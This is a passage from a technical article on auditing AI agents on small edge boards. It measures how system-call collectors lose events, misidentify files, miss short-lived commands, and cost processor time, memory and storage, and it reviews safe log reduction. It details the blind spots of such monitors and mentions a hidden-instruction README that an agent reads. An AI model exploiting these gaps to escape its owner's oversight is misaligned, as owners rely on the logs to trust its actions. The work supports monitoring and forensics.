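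Althaus and colleagues tested smaller devices under more ordinary use. They ran ftrace and their eAudit-style tracer side by side on Pixel 9 phones while a script sent each of 100 popular apps 1,000 random inputs, one every half second. On average, ftrace missed 37.75% of the events that either tracer caught, and their tracer missed 4.27%. The true losses could be higher, since events that both tracers missed aren't counted. Running two tracers at once also puts more load on the phone than running one.

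### One busy process can crowd out the others

Most collectors send events from all processes through the same logging program. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single very active program can therefore cause the collector to lose events from unrelated programs. This can happen by accident. If an agent compiles a large program while another task changes a configuration file, the collector may lose the record of that change.

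The test for losses ran one process per core, each writing at the required rate for 30 seconds, on machines of four sizes. With one core and 2 GB of memory, sysdig lost 31% of events on a virtual machine and 33% on a physical one. With 32 cores and 64 GB, it lost 98.5% and 98.9%, respectively. Sysdig processed events on a single thread regardless of machine size, so with more cores, that thread had more events to handle.

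This helps small boards somewhat, because they can't generate events as quickly as a server can, but their storage may be slower. Sekar and colleagues noticed that collectors lost far more data on versions of Fedora that compress files by default, because compression slowed the writing of the log. A memory card is usually much slower than the solid-state drives in these tests, so a board that logs to a card might start losing data at a lower event rate than expected from its processor. I/O-heavy work by the agent would also compete with the log for the card.

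The two studies disagree about auditd. Sekar and colleagues found that it lost nothing but slowed the workload, while Jiang and colleagues found that it dropped nearly everything once the busy process reached 1% of its top speed. The difference may come from configuration, since Linux has a setting for how long a program must wait when the audit queue is full. Either way, an owner can learn very little about a collector's losses from its name, and would learn more by running `echo` 50,000 times on the actual board and counting the entries.

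Jiang and colleagues' solution, NoDrop, gives each thread a separate buffer. When the buffer is full, the thread must use its own share of processor time to process its events before it can continue. A busy program therefore slows itself down without affecting other programs' records. NoDrop lost no events on any of the machines, including those with one core and 2 GB.

### Events without names

A log can contain every event and still produce a broken graph, because an event is of little use if nobody can tell which file or process it refers to. Early in 2026, Kimm, Mishra and Sekar, in *Minding the Gap*, examined data from Engagement 5, the latest exercise in DARPA's Transparent Computing programme . They chose the recording made with TRACE, a system based on auditd, because it was the most complete one they had come across. It contained:

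- 158,850 files that events referred to but that the data didn't identify;
- 11,600 processes with the same problem;
- 2,851,321 files, over 75% of the total, with no recorded operation such as a read or a write.

About 90% of the files without recorded operations were pipes. A pipe carries one program's output to another's input, so a pipe that no program reads or writes makes little sense. Of the pipes with recorded operations, 6% had only reads or only writes.

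Much of this comes from how Linux refers to open files. When a process opens a file, the kernel gives it a small number called a file descriptor, and later reads and writes carry only that number. The file's path appears only in the event that records the opening. If the collector starts after that event or loses it, the log has no path for the later reads and writes. In the earlier example, the backward trace from the upload would reach the shell and then an unidentified file instead of `site.sh`, and it would not reach the download server.

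Processes can also copy a descriptor to a new number. A system that identifies pipes by their descriptors, as TRACE does, can then give the two ends of one pipe different names, which breaks the audit trail at that pipe.

Terminals cause the opposite error. Suppose one user's program writes to the terminal `/dev/pts/4`. After that user logs out, another user gets the same terminal and runs a program that reads from it. The graph will show data flowing from the first program to the second, although the output went to the first user's screen and the input came from the second user's keyboard. Kimm and colleagues counted about 4 billion possible paths through terminals and similar devices in the DARPA data, all of them false, though they are a small fraction of the trillions of paths in the graph. A harness that runs commands through terminals could create such false links between unrelated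 tasks.

Events also arrived out of order. Each processor core has its own clock, and Kimm and colleagues have seen the clocks differ by hundreds of nanoseconds. Each core may also have its own buffer, so the logger can receive a new process's first actions before the event that created the process. In the DARPA recording, some processes appear to keep acting after they exit. Tracing relies on the order of events, so ordering errors can change its result. If events 7 and 8 in the example were swapped in the log, the shell would appear to have read the private key before writing the report, and the trace of the upload would include the key. Such a swap is less likely between two calls by the same shell than between calls by processes on different cores.

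### Filling the gaps from the kernel

The kernel has most of the missing information while the processes are still running. Kimm and colleagues built Improv, an extension of eAudit, to retrieve it before writing the log. Improv makes four changes:

- It computes a 64-bit identifier for each file, pipe or socket from the kernel's own data, such as the inode number and the device. The identifier stays the same when a process copies a descriptor or someone renames the file, so both ends of a pipe match.
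- When an event refers to an unknown process or file, Improv looks it up in `/proc`, a directory through which Linux publishes information about running processes. There it can find the program's path, command line and parent, and the path behind a descriptor.
- It uses separate names for a terminal's input and output, which removes the false links.
- It gives each event a number from a single counter shared by all cores. It also holds back the identity of a new process until it has matched the two records of the process's creation.

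eAudit and Improv ran in parallel in a test of about 52,000 system calls on a 12-core PC, which was deliberately chosen because it was already running many programs. eAudit left 75 of 190 processes and 91 of 2,561 objects unidentified, and it put 1,560 events out of order. Improv had none of these problems. In three longer tests with 62.7 million events, Improv reordered all 2.21 million misplaced events and identified everything except five short-lived objects.

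eAudit lost no events in two separate studies, but it could not identify 39% of the processes in this test, mainly because they had started before it did. On a board set up to run an agent, starting the collector at boot, before the harness, should prevent many of these cases.

The counts include every blank Improv filled, whether or not it did so correctly. The lookup also has to happen while the process still exists. Many of the commands an agent runs finish almost immediately, so Improv would need to have recorded their creation.

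### Polling misses short-lived processes

Some collectors take a snapshot of the running processes and open connections at regular intervals instead of receiving events from the kernel. The same method works on Linux, macOS and Windows, but it misses anything that starts and ends between two snapshots. Unlike losses from an overflowing buffer, these gaps can occur on an idle machine.

Wong and Chen measured the effect with ExecWeave's portable collector on a Linux computer. A test program waited a random time, started a child process that slept for a set time, and held a network connection open for the same time. It kept its own record of the child's process ID and lifetime, so the researchers could check what the collector had missed. They tried eight sleep times and six polling intervals, with 30 runs of each combination.

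If a process lives for L milliseconds and snapshots come every T milliseconds, an ideal collector would catch it with probability L/T, or with certainty if L is at least T. The results roughly follow this rule:

| Requested sleep | Median lifetime | Polling interval | Ideal chance | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 16 ms | 20 ms | 82% | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| 5 ms | 16 ms | 500 ms | 3% | 0 of 30 |
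| 50 ms | 61 ms | 100 ms | 61% | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| 250 ms | 263 ms | 500 ms | 53% | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| 500 ms | 513 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 30 of 30 |

Starting and stopping the child process took about 11 milliseconds, so a 5-millisecond sleep produced a 16-millisecond lifetime. The collector did somewhat worse than the ideal with the shortest processes, probably because it can't always take its snapshots on time. The overall pattern is clear, although differences of ten percentage points mean little with only 30 runs per combination.

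An agent's shell commands often finish within a few milliseconds. A collector that polls twice a second would record the long-running harness but miss many of the commands that read, moved or deleted the owner's files.

### What a missing event proves

If an action leaves an event in the log with probability d, finding no such event multiplies the odds that the action happened by 1 − d. For example, if there is a 50% chance that an agent ran a very short command, an empty log lowers that chance to about 29% at the 60% detection rate that Wong and Chen measured with 20-millisecond polling. With 500-millisecond polling, the chance hardly changes. For an action on a remote server, d is zero, so the board's log gives no evidence about whether it happened.

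Most actions produce several events, so an action can still appear in the log even if some of its events are lost. If a collector lost 60% of events independently, it would lose all ten events of a ten-event action only 0.6% of the time. But full buffers tend to drop runs of neighbouring events, so the real chance of losing all ten could be much higher.

To rule an action out, an investigator needs to establish that:

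- the action would have taken place on this host, through calls that the collector hooks and its filters keep;
- the collector was running before the relevant processes started, or has since identified them;
- the collector lost no events during the period in question.

Lost events can be detected if the collector numbers events in the kernel before they enter a buffer, because each lost event then leaves a gap in the sequence. A polling collector can't detect its losses this way, because it can't count processes it never encountered. A cryptographic seal on the log doesn't reveal these losses either, because it protects only the events that reached the log.

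If all three conditions hold, the owner in the example can conclude that no process on the board read `device.key` between the start of the log and the writing of the report. The key may still be unsafe, since someone may have copied it to another machine before the log began. If the conditions don't all hold, the events in the log still count as evidence. The owner could use a log missing nine out of ten events to prove that the shell opened the key, but not to rule out other actions by the agent.

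## The cost of recording in processor time, memory and storage

A collector that captures every event can still use too many resources to be left running. When Sekar and colleagues tested auditd on a two-core laptop, it kept every event but made the work take several times as long. They also note that operators may switch off a resource-heavy collector when a machine is busy, and that an attacker can wait for a busy period or create one. An agent could create one by accident by running a large test suite.

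For *Are we there yet?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten managers at companies that use or sell monitoring software, then sent a questionnaire to security engineers and kept 37 replies. The most common answers for acceptable overhead were less than 3% extra running time and less than 100 MB of memory on the monitored machine. Eight of the ten managers ranked overhead above every other factor, including detection accuracy. Yet of 20 research papers on detecting or investigating attacks with provenance graphs, 19 hadn't measured overhead, because they relied on somebody else's collector.

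Those limits suit companies with thousands of busy servers, where 3% of the processor time is a significant expense. A board that reads a soil sensor every hour is idle almost all day, so its owner might never notice a 10% slowdown but would notice if the board ran out of memory or filled its storage card.

### Where the time goes

Recording has five stages, and the agent's commands have to wait for only some of them:

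| Stage | What happens | Does the agent's command wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | The kernel runs the collector's code, which gathers the details of the event | Yes |
| Copy | The code puts a record in a buffer, and a logging program takes it out | Only for the first part |
| Write | The logging program writes the record to a disk or card | Normally no |
| Build | A program turns the log into a graph | No |
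| Query | An investigator traces an event through the graph | No |

*Ellipsis* (Bansal, Kandikuppa and colleagues, 2022) reports that Linux's own audit system buffers an event in the kernel before returning control to the program, then does the rest of the work in the background. The researchers studied the system with a drone autopilot and a video-analysis program. Apart from a few outliers, they could measure and bound the delay added to each system call. On a board that also drives motors, that bound matters more than the average delay.

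Houssel and colleagues compared different kinds of eBPF hook on a 24-core host, keeping the rest of the collector the same and measuring ten runs of each set-up. The kind with the least overhead added 0.76% to the processor time of a web workload, 1.15% to one that started processes and 8.12% to one that wrote files. The kind with the most overhead, which interrupts the processor at every event, added 1.66%, 1.30% and 9.10%. The choice of hook therefore made much less difference than the workload did.

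These figures are for one kind of event per workload, with a hook only at the start of the operation. A collector that discards failed operations usually needs a second hook at the end, which adds overhead. An older method, `ptrace`, is slow because it switches back and forth between the kernel and a separate tracing program, but it may still be the only choice inside a container with no access to the host.

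**The copy.** Sekar and colleagues give the collector's processor time per event as

T = t_b + t_q/p + t_s/(w·p)

where t_b is the time to gather and copy the data, t_q the time to queue a message, and t_s the time to wake the logging program. Each message holds p events, and the logger wakes once every w messages. On the two-core laptop, queueing took 2.26 microseconds and waking took 20.6, about three and seven times as long as on their 12-core desktop. eAudit's batching (p = 100, w = 8) cuts the two together from 22.9 microseconds per event to about 0.05.

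Batching should also help on a Pi Zero 2 W, which is unlikely to be faster than the laptop. But the benefit would be small on a board that produces few events. At 500 events a second, queueing and waking without batching would take only about 1.1% of one core on the laptop.

Larger records also take longer to copy. When the researchers padded eAudit's 17-byte records to roughly the size of sysdig's, eAudit's overhead rose by less than half for workloads on one or two cores, but 11-fold for a workload on 12 cores.

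Dong and colleagues had their collectors write to a file held in memory, so their overhead figures exclude writing to storage and are a lower bound. On a board with a slow memory card, those writes could add a lot of overhead.

Building a provenance graph is fairly quick. Wong and Chen added 50,000 events to one in 0.58 seconds and spent another 0.25 seconds converting it to JSON. At that speed, adding a day's events at 50 a second would take less than a minute, excluding the conversion. However, their test graph had only about 10,000 nodes, and a real one keeps growing.

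Memory is the bigger obstacle. Dong and colleagues ran HOLMES, which looks for attacks in provenance graphs, on three DARPA recordings, each of a single machine, and it used between 3.9 and 9.6 GB of memory. UNICORN, which processes the graph in slices, needed about 250 MB, but that is still half the memory of a Pi Zero 2 W. These memory requirements are another reason to build the graph on a different computer.

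Querying a provenance graph uses resources only when somebody investigates. *ProGQL* (2025), which presents a query system for these graphs, reports that investigating an attack often means scanning hundreds of millions of events. A board that logs 500 events a second would record 100 million in a little over two days.

### Background work on a single core

Logging can run in the background without making the agent wait only if the machine has a spare core. On a single-core machine, the logging program and the agent's commands have to take turns.

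Dong and colleagues measured how much recording slowed the web server Nginx on physical machines with 1, 4, 16 and 32 cores. Sysdig made each request take 70% longer on one core, 26% longer on four and about 15% longer on 16 or 32. With Auditd, requests took 597% longer on one core, 101% longer on four and 35% longer on 16 or 32. LTTng, another Linux tracer, added the least time, at 25% on one core and 11% on four. Dong and colleagues attribute the trend to the collectors being single-threaded, so each can use only one core and leaves the others free.

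The same collector has more overhead on a small machine, so published results from large servers are likely to understate the overhead on a single-core device and, to a lesser extent, on a four-core board.

### Measured overheads

The main published figures come from very different tests:

| Collector | Tested by | Machine | Workload | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| auditd | Dong and colleagues | 1 core, 2 GB | Nginx; OpenSSL encryption | 10 | 597%; 2.9% longer |
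| sysdig | Dong and colleagues | 1 core, 2 GB | Nginx; OpenSSL encryption | 10 | 70%; 0.5% longer |
| auditd | Sekar and colleagues | 12 cores, 16 GB | Mail server; `echo` script | Not stated | 900%; 118% extra processor time |
| sysdig | Sekar and colleagues | 12 cores, 16 GB | Mail server; `echo` script | Not stated | 65%; 57% extra processor time |
| eAudit | Sekar and colleagues | 12 cores, 16 GB | Mail server; `echo` script | Not stated | 4%; 5% extra processor time |
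| AgentSight | Zheng and colleagues | Server | Three Claude Code tasks | 3 per task | 2.9% longer on average |
| Agent-Warden | Cui and colleagues | 8-core Arm edge machine | Synthetic process and file operations | 90 | 3.5% longer |
| Agent-Warden, two versions | Cui and colleagues | 16-core x86 machine | Synthetic process and file operations | 90 | 0.2%; 1.1% longer |
| ExecWeave's polling collector | Wong and Chen | Linux computer | Short, medium and long file and process jobs | 30, 30 and 10 pairs | 409%; 85%; 62% longer |

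The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they don't show that Agent-Warden has the lowest overhead. For eAudit, Sekar and colleagues compared the collector's processor time with the workload's, and the average over seven workloads was 3.1%. The elapsed time for the same workloads rose by 18%. Without the three workloads they had designed to make system calls as fast as possible, the increase was 5.8%.

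Overhead can depend even more on the workload than on the collector. On one machine, auditd added 597% overhead to Nginx but 2.9% to OpenSSL, because encryption is mostly computation and makes few system calls. An agent's commands include both computation and work that makes many system calls.

AgentSight and Agent-Warden are faster than eAudit partly because they record less.

Losing events also makes a collector's overhead look lower, because it doesn't process the events it drops. CamFlow's overhead on the mail-server workload was 50% on the desktop, where it lost a significant share of events. On the laptop, Sekar and colleagues slowed the workload until the losses fell below 10%, and the overhead was 362%. The slower machine probably explains part of that gap, but not all of it, because sysdig's overhead rose much less, from 65% to 165%.

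### How far to trust the figures for agents

AgentSight's 2.9% is the only figure in the table from a real agent at work. With recording on, exploring a code repository took 132.3 seconds instead of 128.0, writing code took 23.6 instead of 22.5, and compiling took 92.7 instead of 92.4. With three runs of each, these differences could easily be chance. In their later AgentCgroup study, Zheng and colleagues gave an agent the same task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. Variation that large makes a 3% effect almost impossible to detect.

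AgentSight's percentage also includes time the agent spent waiting for its model, when the collector had little to record. In AgentCgroup, tools accounted for about 20% of an agent's active time with one model and 35% with another. If a collector slowed the tools by 10% and nothing else, the whole task would take only 2 to 3.5% longer. AgentSight's result is therefore compatible with a noticeable slowdown of the tools themselves. The whole-task figure is enough for an owner who cares only about when the task finishes, but it is little help in predicting how the collector would affect other programs on the board.

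Agent-Warden has better statistics but a less realistic workload. Its test ran 1,000 cycles of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files. The test took 8.30 seconds on the Arm machine and 1.57 seconds on the x86 machine. Recording added about 0.29 seconds on Arm and less than 0.02 seconds on x86, where individual rounds varied by more than this added time. The Arm figure is the most useful one here for an edge host, although that machine had eight cores, twice as many as a Raspberry Pi 5.

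ExecWeave's 409% overhead comes from a job that took only 0.09 seconds without the collector, and it includes the time to start and stop the collector. The collector lengthened the longest job from 4.1 to 6.7 seconds. Comparing the medium and long jobs removes most of the fixed time and still gives an overhead of about 50%.

A polling collector has to examine processes and connections at every interval, even if nothing has changed, so it isn't necessarily lighter than hooking every call. ExecWeave, which uses polling, also monitors the file system, and its tests don't show how much overhead each part adds. Wong and Chen say their results don't support calling it low-overhead. Polling also misses short-lived commands, so it is hard to recommend for a Linux board that can run eBPF.

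None of these tests ran an agent on a small board. *ProvLight* (2023) comes closer because it took measurements on a battery-powered device with a 600 MHz processor and 256 MB of memory, but it captured workflow provenance, which the application reports about itself. It also found no existing capture tools designed for such devices and no established benchmark for provenance systems, which helps explain why the figures above are so hard to compare.

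### The load an agent puts on its host

The resources available to a collector depend on how much the agent leaves free. In AgentCgroup, Zheng and colleagues recorded Claude Code's processor and memory use every second over 144 software-engineering tasks on a workstation with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory. Claude Code used a hosted model in 33 of the tasks and a model running on a local graphics card in the other 111.

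The agent's average processor load was light, at about 13% of one core with the hosted model and 8% with the local one. The harness used a steady 185 MB of memory, and the processes its tools started used nearly all the rest.

Those processes arrived in bursts of one or two seconds. Memory use could change by 2.9 GB within a second, and in the most extreme task it peaked at 4,060 MB, compared with an average of 264 MB. With the hosted model, 98.5% of the large memory bursts occurred during tool calls, which took up 28.5% of the time.

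Memory use depended more on the command than on the tool that ran it. File exploration added 4.5 MB on average, whereas test runs could add more than 500 MB, even though both might go through the same shell tool.

Agents also ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of the hosted-model tasks and 97% of the others, and in one case 56 times in a row. A collector would record almost the same burst of events each time.

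Zheng and colleagues didn't count system calls, so the event rate during these bursts is unknown. But because test suites and package installers start many processes and open many files, events probably arrive fastest when the least memory is free.

### What is left for a collector

Processor time seems to be the smallest problem. An agent alternates between short bursts of activity and long waits for its model, and the logger can catch up during the waits. Until it does, a buffer has to hold the events. If a two-second burst produces 40,000 events and the logger removes none until the burst ends, the buffer needs 0.7 MB at eAudit's 17 bytes per record, or 34 MB at auditd's 850 bytes.

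Memory is a tighter constraint than processor time. According to Dong and colleagues, auditd uses 65.9 MB on any machine, mostly for a fixed-size buffer. Sysdig and LTTng allocate a buffer for each core, so their memory use grows with the number of cores. On four cores, Sysdig needs 62 MB and LTTng needs 24 MB, which puts all three tools within the 100 MB that the industry respondents wanted.

On a Pi Zero 2 W, Claude Code would use 185 MB of memory and leave 327 MB for the operating system, the tools and the collector. Sysdig would take almost a fifth of that remainder. PicoClaw, which is advertised as using 10 MB, would leave much more room, but sysdig would then use six times as much memory as the harness it was recording. An owner can shrink the buffers, but they will then overflow sooner.

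The main risk to the collector is the memory that the agent's tools use. A test run that needs 500 MB won't fit on a 512 MB board, even with nothing recording it. When Linux runs out of memory, it starts killing processes, and the collector could be one of them.

Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the general problem of memory shortage on a four-core machine with 1,100 MB available. They replayed the memory use of three agent runs that together needed about 1,233 MB, and Linux killed one of them. With their controller, which slows low-priority processes when memory is short, all three finished.

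Their prototype needs a modified kernel, but ordinary Linux can cap the memory of a group of processes. An owner could put the agent's tools in a capped group and keep the collector outside it. A tool that tried to use too much memory would then fail without crashing the collector.

### A storage budget

The size of a log depends on the event rate r and the average record size b:

bytes per day = r × b × 86,400

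A board that records 500 events a second at 200 bytes each writes 8.64 GB a day and fills a 32 GB card in 3.7 days. Keeping six months of logs, as some record-keeping rules may require, would take about 1.6 TB. The managers whom Dong and colleagues interviewed wanted between 15 and 100 MB a day per machine, so this board would write about 86 times the highest amount they wanted.

Both inputs were guesses, however, and Dong and colleagues provide measured values for several datasets. The three DARPA recordings cover one machine each for 11 days, and the last row averages five computers in a simulated office network:

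| Source | Events per second | Bytes per event | GB per day | Time to fill 32 GB | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed values | 500 | 200 | 8.6 | 3.7 days | 1.6 TB |
| DARPA Trace | 76 | 925 | 6.1 | 5 days | 1.1 TB |
| DARPA Cadets | 17 | 1,013 | 1.5 | 22 days | 270 GB |
| DARPA Theia | 11 | 810 | 0.8 | 41 days | 144 GB |
| Simulated office, per machine | 10 | 483 | 0.4 | 80 days | 74 GB |

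The assumed event rate was 7 to 50 times too high for these machines, but the assumed record size was too low, so the errors partly cancel. *DEHYDRATOR* (2025), a paper on storing provenance graphs, likewise puts audit logs at gigabytes a day for a single machine.

Record size varies greatly between collectors. Sysdig's records average 175 bytes and eAudit's 17, even though both contain the same information about each call. At Trace's event rate and 20 bytes per event, a board would write about 130 MB a day, or 24 GB in six months. A 32 GB card would just about hold these logs, but not the operating system and the agent's files as well.

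An agent that writes software would exceed this budget. Sekar and colleagues recorded 27 million system calls while compiling the Linux kernel once, about as many events as the Trace machine produced in four days. The log took 605 MB with eAudit and 5.03 GB with sysdig, so a 32 GB card would hold the logs of about 50 such compilations with eAudit or six with sysdig. Few people would compile a kernel on a small board, but an agent that keeps rerunning a test suite could generate a similar volume over a few days.

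Companies that log many machines often store much less per machine. In another of Dong and colleagues' datasets, a commercial security product gathered about 17 million events from more than 300 machines in five days, or at most 12 MB a day per machine. Slack's *Syscall Auditing at Scale* reports hundreds of gigabytes a day from about 5,500 server instances, or very roughly 40 to 160 MB each. Slack chose which system calls to log, and the commercial product must also have been highly selective, since it averaged about one event every eight seconds per machine. Logs of that size are easy to store, but they may not contain the file reads and writes that a trace depends on.

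Full recording looks practical on a board that waters plants or checks a network if the records are compact, but not on one that builds software all day, at least if the card is the only storage.

### Wear, energy and bandwidth

A memory card can rewrite each of its cells only a limited number of times. If a card of capacity C survives N complete rewrites, the log adds D bytes a day, and the card physically writes A bytes for every byte of log, its lifetime is roughly

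C × N / (D × A) days

A 32 GB card that survives 1,000 rewrites (N = 1,000) and receives 8.64 GB of log a day lasts about ten years if it writes exactly what it receives (A = 1). But cards have to erase flash in large blocks, so many small writes can make the card physically write far more data than the log contains. With A = 10, the same card lasts about one year. These values of N and A are illustrative, and cheap cards rarely come with reliable figures for either.

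Writing to the storage card in larger batches reduces wear, but records still in memory are lost if the power fails. On a board without a battery, the owner has to choose between a longer-lived card and a record of the last few seconds before a crash, which may be what an investigator most wants.

Energy use is harder to estimate because the studies in the overhead table measured time, not power. On a board plugged into the wall, a few per cent of extra processor time hardly matters. On a battery, waking a processor that would otherwise be asleep may use more energy than the extra processing itself. The device in *ProvLight* had a 650 mAh battery at 3.7 volts, which stores about 2.4 watt-hours. A collector that raised the average power draw by 50 milliwatts would use that much energy by itself in two days.

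Sending the log elsewhere uses the network instead of the card. The assumed 8.64 GB a day needs a steady 0.8 megabits a second, which a home connection can usually spare. Over a mobile connection, the log would use about 260 GB a month, probably far more than the agent's own traffic. At DARPA Cadets' rate, it would still use about 44 GB a month. The managers in Dong and colleagues' interviews who gave a figure for network use wanted no more than 100 MB a day.

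Network interruptions increase the bandwidth a board needs, because it has to upload the backlog while new events keep arriving. If a board with a 2-megabit-per-second uplink goes offline for a day while recording at the assumed rate of 0.8 megabits a second, it needs 16 hours to clear the backlog after the connection returns, because new events leave only 1.2 megabits a second for it. If the link can carry only 0.8 megabits a second, the backlog stays on the card.

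## Reducing the log and sending it off the device

Many of the events a collector records are repetitive. A program that writes a report line by line may make a thousand `write` calls to the same file, and a trace through that file would give the same result if the log kept only one of them. Removing the repeats saves storage and bandwidth, but it is only worthwhile if the investigator can still trust the traces afterwards.

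A reduction is safe if every backward and forward trace gives the same answer on the reduced log as on the original. This standard is demanding because nobody knows in advance where an investigation will start. Keeping a random sample of events falls far short of it. In *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2016) point out that errors multiply as a trace moves along the graph, so one false link can bring in hundreds of unrelated nodes within a few steps.

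### When two events can become one

Suppose the log contains two events of the same type from node u to node v, first e₁ and then e₂. Xu and colleagues' rule allows one event, lasting from the start of e₁ to the end of e₂, to replace both if two conditions hold:

- Nothing flows into u between them. Otherwise, e₂ could carry something that e₁ could not.
- Nothing flows out of v between them. Otherwise, the outgoing data could include what e₁ delivered but not what e₂ delivered.

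For events that take time, "between" means that no event into u overlaps the period from the end of e₁ to the end of e₂, and no event out of v overlaps the period from the start of e₁ to the start of e₂.

In the equipment report example, suppose the shell writes to `report.txt` a thousand times. If it reads nothing between writes and no other program opens the report, each write merges with the one before, and the log keeps a single event. But if the shell reads a line of `site.conf` before each write, the reads and writes alternate, so the rule merges nothing and the log keeps all 2,000 events.

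Now suppose the shell writes the report at time 7 and reads `device.key` at time 8. `uploader` reads the report at time 10 and uploads it, and the shell writes the report again at time 12. Both conditions fail. If a program merged the two writes anyway, the log would show one write lasting from 7 to 12. The backward trace from the upload reaches the report with a threshold of 10. The merged write began before time 10, so the trace includes it. Because that write ended after time 10, the shell's threshold becomes 10 instead of 7. The key was read at time 8, so the trace adds it to the graph. The owner would suspect the agent of leaking a private key, which the full log rules out.

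### How much each method saves

Xu and colleagues tested their rule on a month of logs from 31 computers in a corporate research laboratory. It removed 56% of the data, so the same disk could hold 2.27 times as much history (2.63 times on Linux and 1.61 on Windows). It did worst on background services that keep alternating between reads and writes.

They therefore added a looser rule for any process with more than 20 events in five seconds. This rule ignores the order of events among the files the process touches and checks only what flows between that group and the rest of the system. It raised the reduction factor to 3.33, with about 0.2% false results, compared with 13.9% for simply merging repeated events within a time window. Finally, dropping events on certain special files and on temporary files used by a single process raised the factor to 4.35.

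Both additions look riskier for an agent's log than for an office network's. A test suite would exceed 20 events in five seconds almost immediately, so the looser rule would apply to busy shells, and an investigator may need the order of their reads and writes. The special files include hardware interfaces under `/dev`, and a program on a Raspberry Pi can switch on a pump through `/dev/gpiochip0`. A filter that treats such files as noise could delete the only system record that the agent ran the pump.

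*Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that shrinks the log further while meeting the same standard. Xu's rule uses only the events around u and v, whereas this method takes into account what each node already depends on. When the shell reads an unchanged `site.conf` for the second time, it gains no new dependency, so that read can be dropped. Without the repeated reads, nothing new flows into the shell between the writes, so the writes can be merged too, which reduces the 2,000 alternating events to two.

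On logs from laboratory servers and a DARPA exercise, this method reduced the number of events by a factor of 7. A variant reached a factor of 9.2 by supporting only the most common kind of investigation, which traces back to an attack's entry point and then forward from there. The factor for Xu's rule on the same data was 1.8.

Hossain and colleagues merge only reads, writes and loads, which typically make up over 95% of events. Process starts, deletions, renames and permission changes all stay in the log. This suits an agent's owner, because a deleted folder is one of the things they are most likely to ask about.

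Two other methods rely on common patterns in how programs use files. LogGC, from the same group as BEEP, removes the events of temporary files that only one process ever used. Hossain and colleagues note that its large savings depend on dividing programs into units of work, and that it saves little with an ordinary system log. A program tends to load the same libraries and settings each time it starts, so NodeMerge (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2018) replaces that set of files in the log with one template.

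| Method | What it removes | Reduction factor | Are traces preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, strict rule | Repeats with no relevant flow in between | 2.27; 1.8 on Hossain and colleagues' data | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, all rules | Also order within bursts, special files and private temporary files | 4.35 | Mostly |
| Hossain and colleagues, full version | Reads, writes and loads that add no dependency | 7 | Yes |
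| Hossain and colleagues, source version | More of the same | 9.2 | For traces back to an entry point and forward from it |
| LogGC | Temporary files used by one process | Small without units of work | Yes, apart from the removed files |
| NodeMerge | Repeated sets of start-up files | Up to 75.7 | Yes, according to its abstract |

The NodeMerge figure comes from the abstract on the research archive CPS-VO. It is a maximum for favourable workloads, so it isn't comparable with the averages above it. An agent that starts `python` hundreds of times a day might come fairly close to such a workload, but one that keeps a single shell open would not.

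Removing events also doesn't shrink the file in proportion. Hossain and colleagues' compact format was already about 8 times smaller than a Linux audit log, and their full method made the file 35.3 times smaller than that log. Removing six in seven events therefore made the compact file only about 4.4 times smaller.

*On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) measures what these methods lose. For each of several attack scenarios, it plots the percentage of the log that a method removes against the percentage of forensic validity that remains. The methods compared include Xu's rule, LogGC-style garbage collection and both of Hossain's versions. This is a much better test than a reduction factor alone, but the scenarios are attacks, and a method could preserve every step of an attack yet lose records of routine work that an agent's owner cares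 about.

### Logging only the agent's processes

A collector can also save space by recording only the agent's process and its descendants, as AgentSight does. This could remove most of the log on a board that also runs a media server, but it would save very little on one where the agent does nearly everything.

That filter is an unsafe reduction by the definition above. In the equipment report example, it drops the upload from the log because cron started `uploader`. A forward trace from the downloaded script then stops at `report.txt`, and a backward trace from the upload server can't start because the server isn't in the log.

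With Agent-Warden's file marks, the log would keep the upload. But `uploader` is marked only when it reads the report, so a collector that records only marked processes would still not show where the program came from.

The marks don't help trace the agent's inputs back to their source. Suppose an unrelated synchronisation job downloads a README containing hidden instructions, and the agent reads it an hour later. The filtered log shows the agent reading the file but not where the file came from. To capture the source, the collector would have had to record the download before anyone could know that the agent would read the file.

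A reasonable compromise would be to log every event from the agent's processes, but only process starts, writes and network connections from other programs. Most file and network operations are reads, so this would still remove a large share of the other programs' events. An investigator could then trace the README back to the job that wrote it and the server the job contacted, but not to the files the job read.

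ProTracer goes further and logs no reads. It keeps a list of what each process has read and attaches that list to every write. Hossain and colleagues show that this can make the log larger. A process that reads n files and then writes m times may need m × n entries, compared with m + n if the log included the reads. For a shell that has read 200 files and makes 1,000 writes, that is 200,000 entries instead of 1,200. ProTracer keeps the lists short by dividing programs into units, which is hard to do reliably for an agent's shell.

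### Snapshots on Raspberry boards

*Cost-effective Attack Forensics by Recording and Correlating File System Changes* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents ARTISAN, which takes a snapshot of the file system every minute and stores only the changes, instead of recording events. During an investigation, it infers what happened from the files' contents. For example, matching text in two files suggests that a program copied one to the other, and a script that contains a command to write to a file probably wrote to it.

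They ran it on three Raspberry boards set up as home hubs, a phone and a personal computer, and compared it with several event loggers, including eAudit. The three boards produced these logs in a week, with the event rates worked out from the number of eAudit's log entries:

| Board | Memory | eAudit events per second | eAudit log | Snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nextcloud file server | 1 GB | 50 | 1,922 MB | 580 MB |
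| OpenHAB home automation | 512 MB | 73 | 2,811 MB | 797 MB |
| Emulated Google hub | 2 GB | 55 | 2,093 MB | 688 MB |

In a simulated mail-server workload on these boards, snapshots added 3.4 to 4.0% to processor time and eAudit added 5.3 to 5.9%. Two systems that rely on Linux's own audit service added 44 to 48%.

The eAudit figures may be more useful to an agent's owner than the snapshot figures. They show that a board with 512 MB of memory can keep a detailed event log, though none of these boards ran an agent. A 32 GB card would hold 11 to 17 weeks of those logs. If Hossain and colleagues' method shrank these logs by a factor of 4.4, they would take up about 440 to 640 MB a week, slightly less than the snapshots, and six months would fit in 11 to 17 GB. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different data and file formats, but it suggests that safe reduction alone might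 solve the storage problem on a lightly used board.

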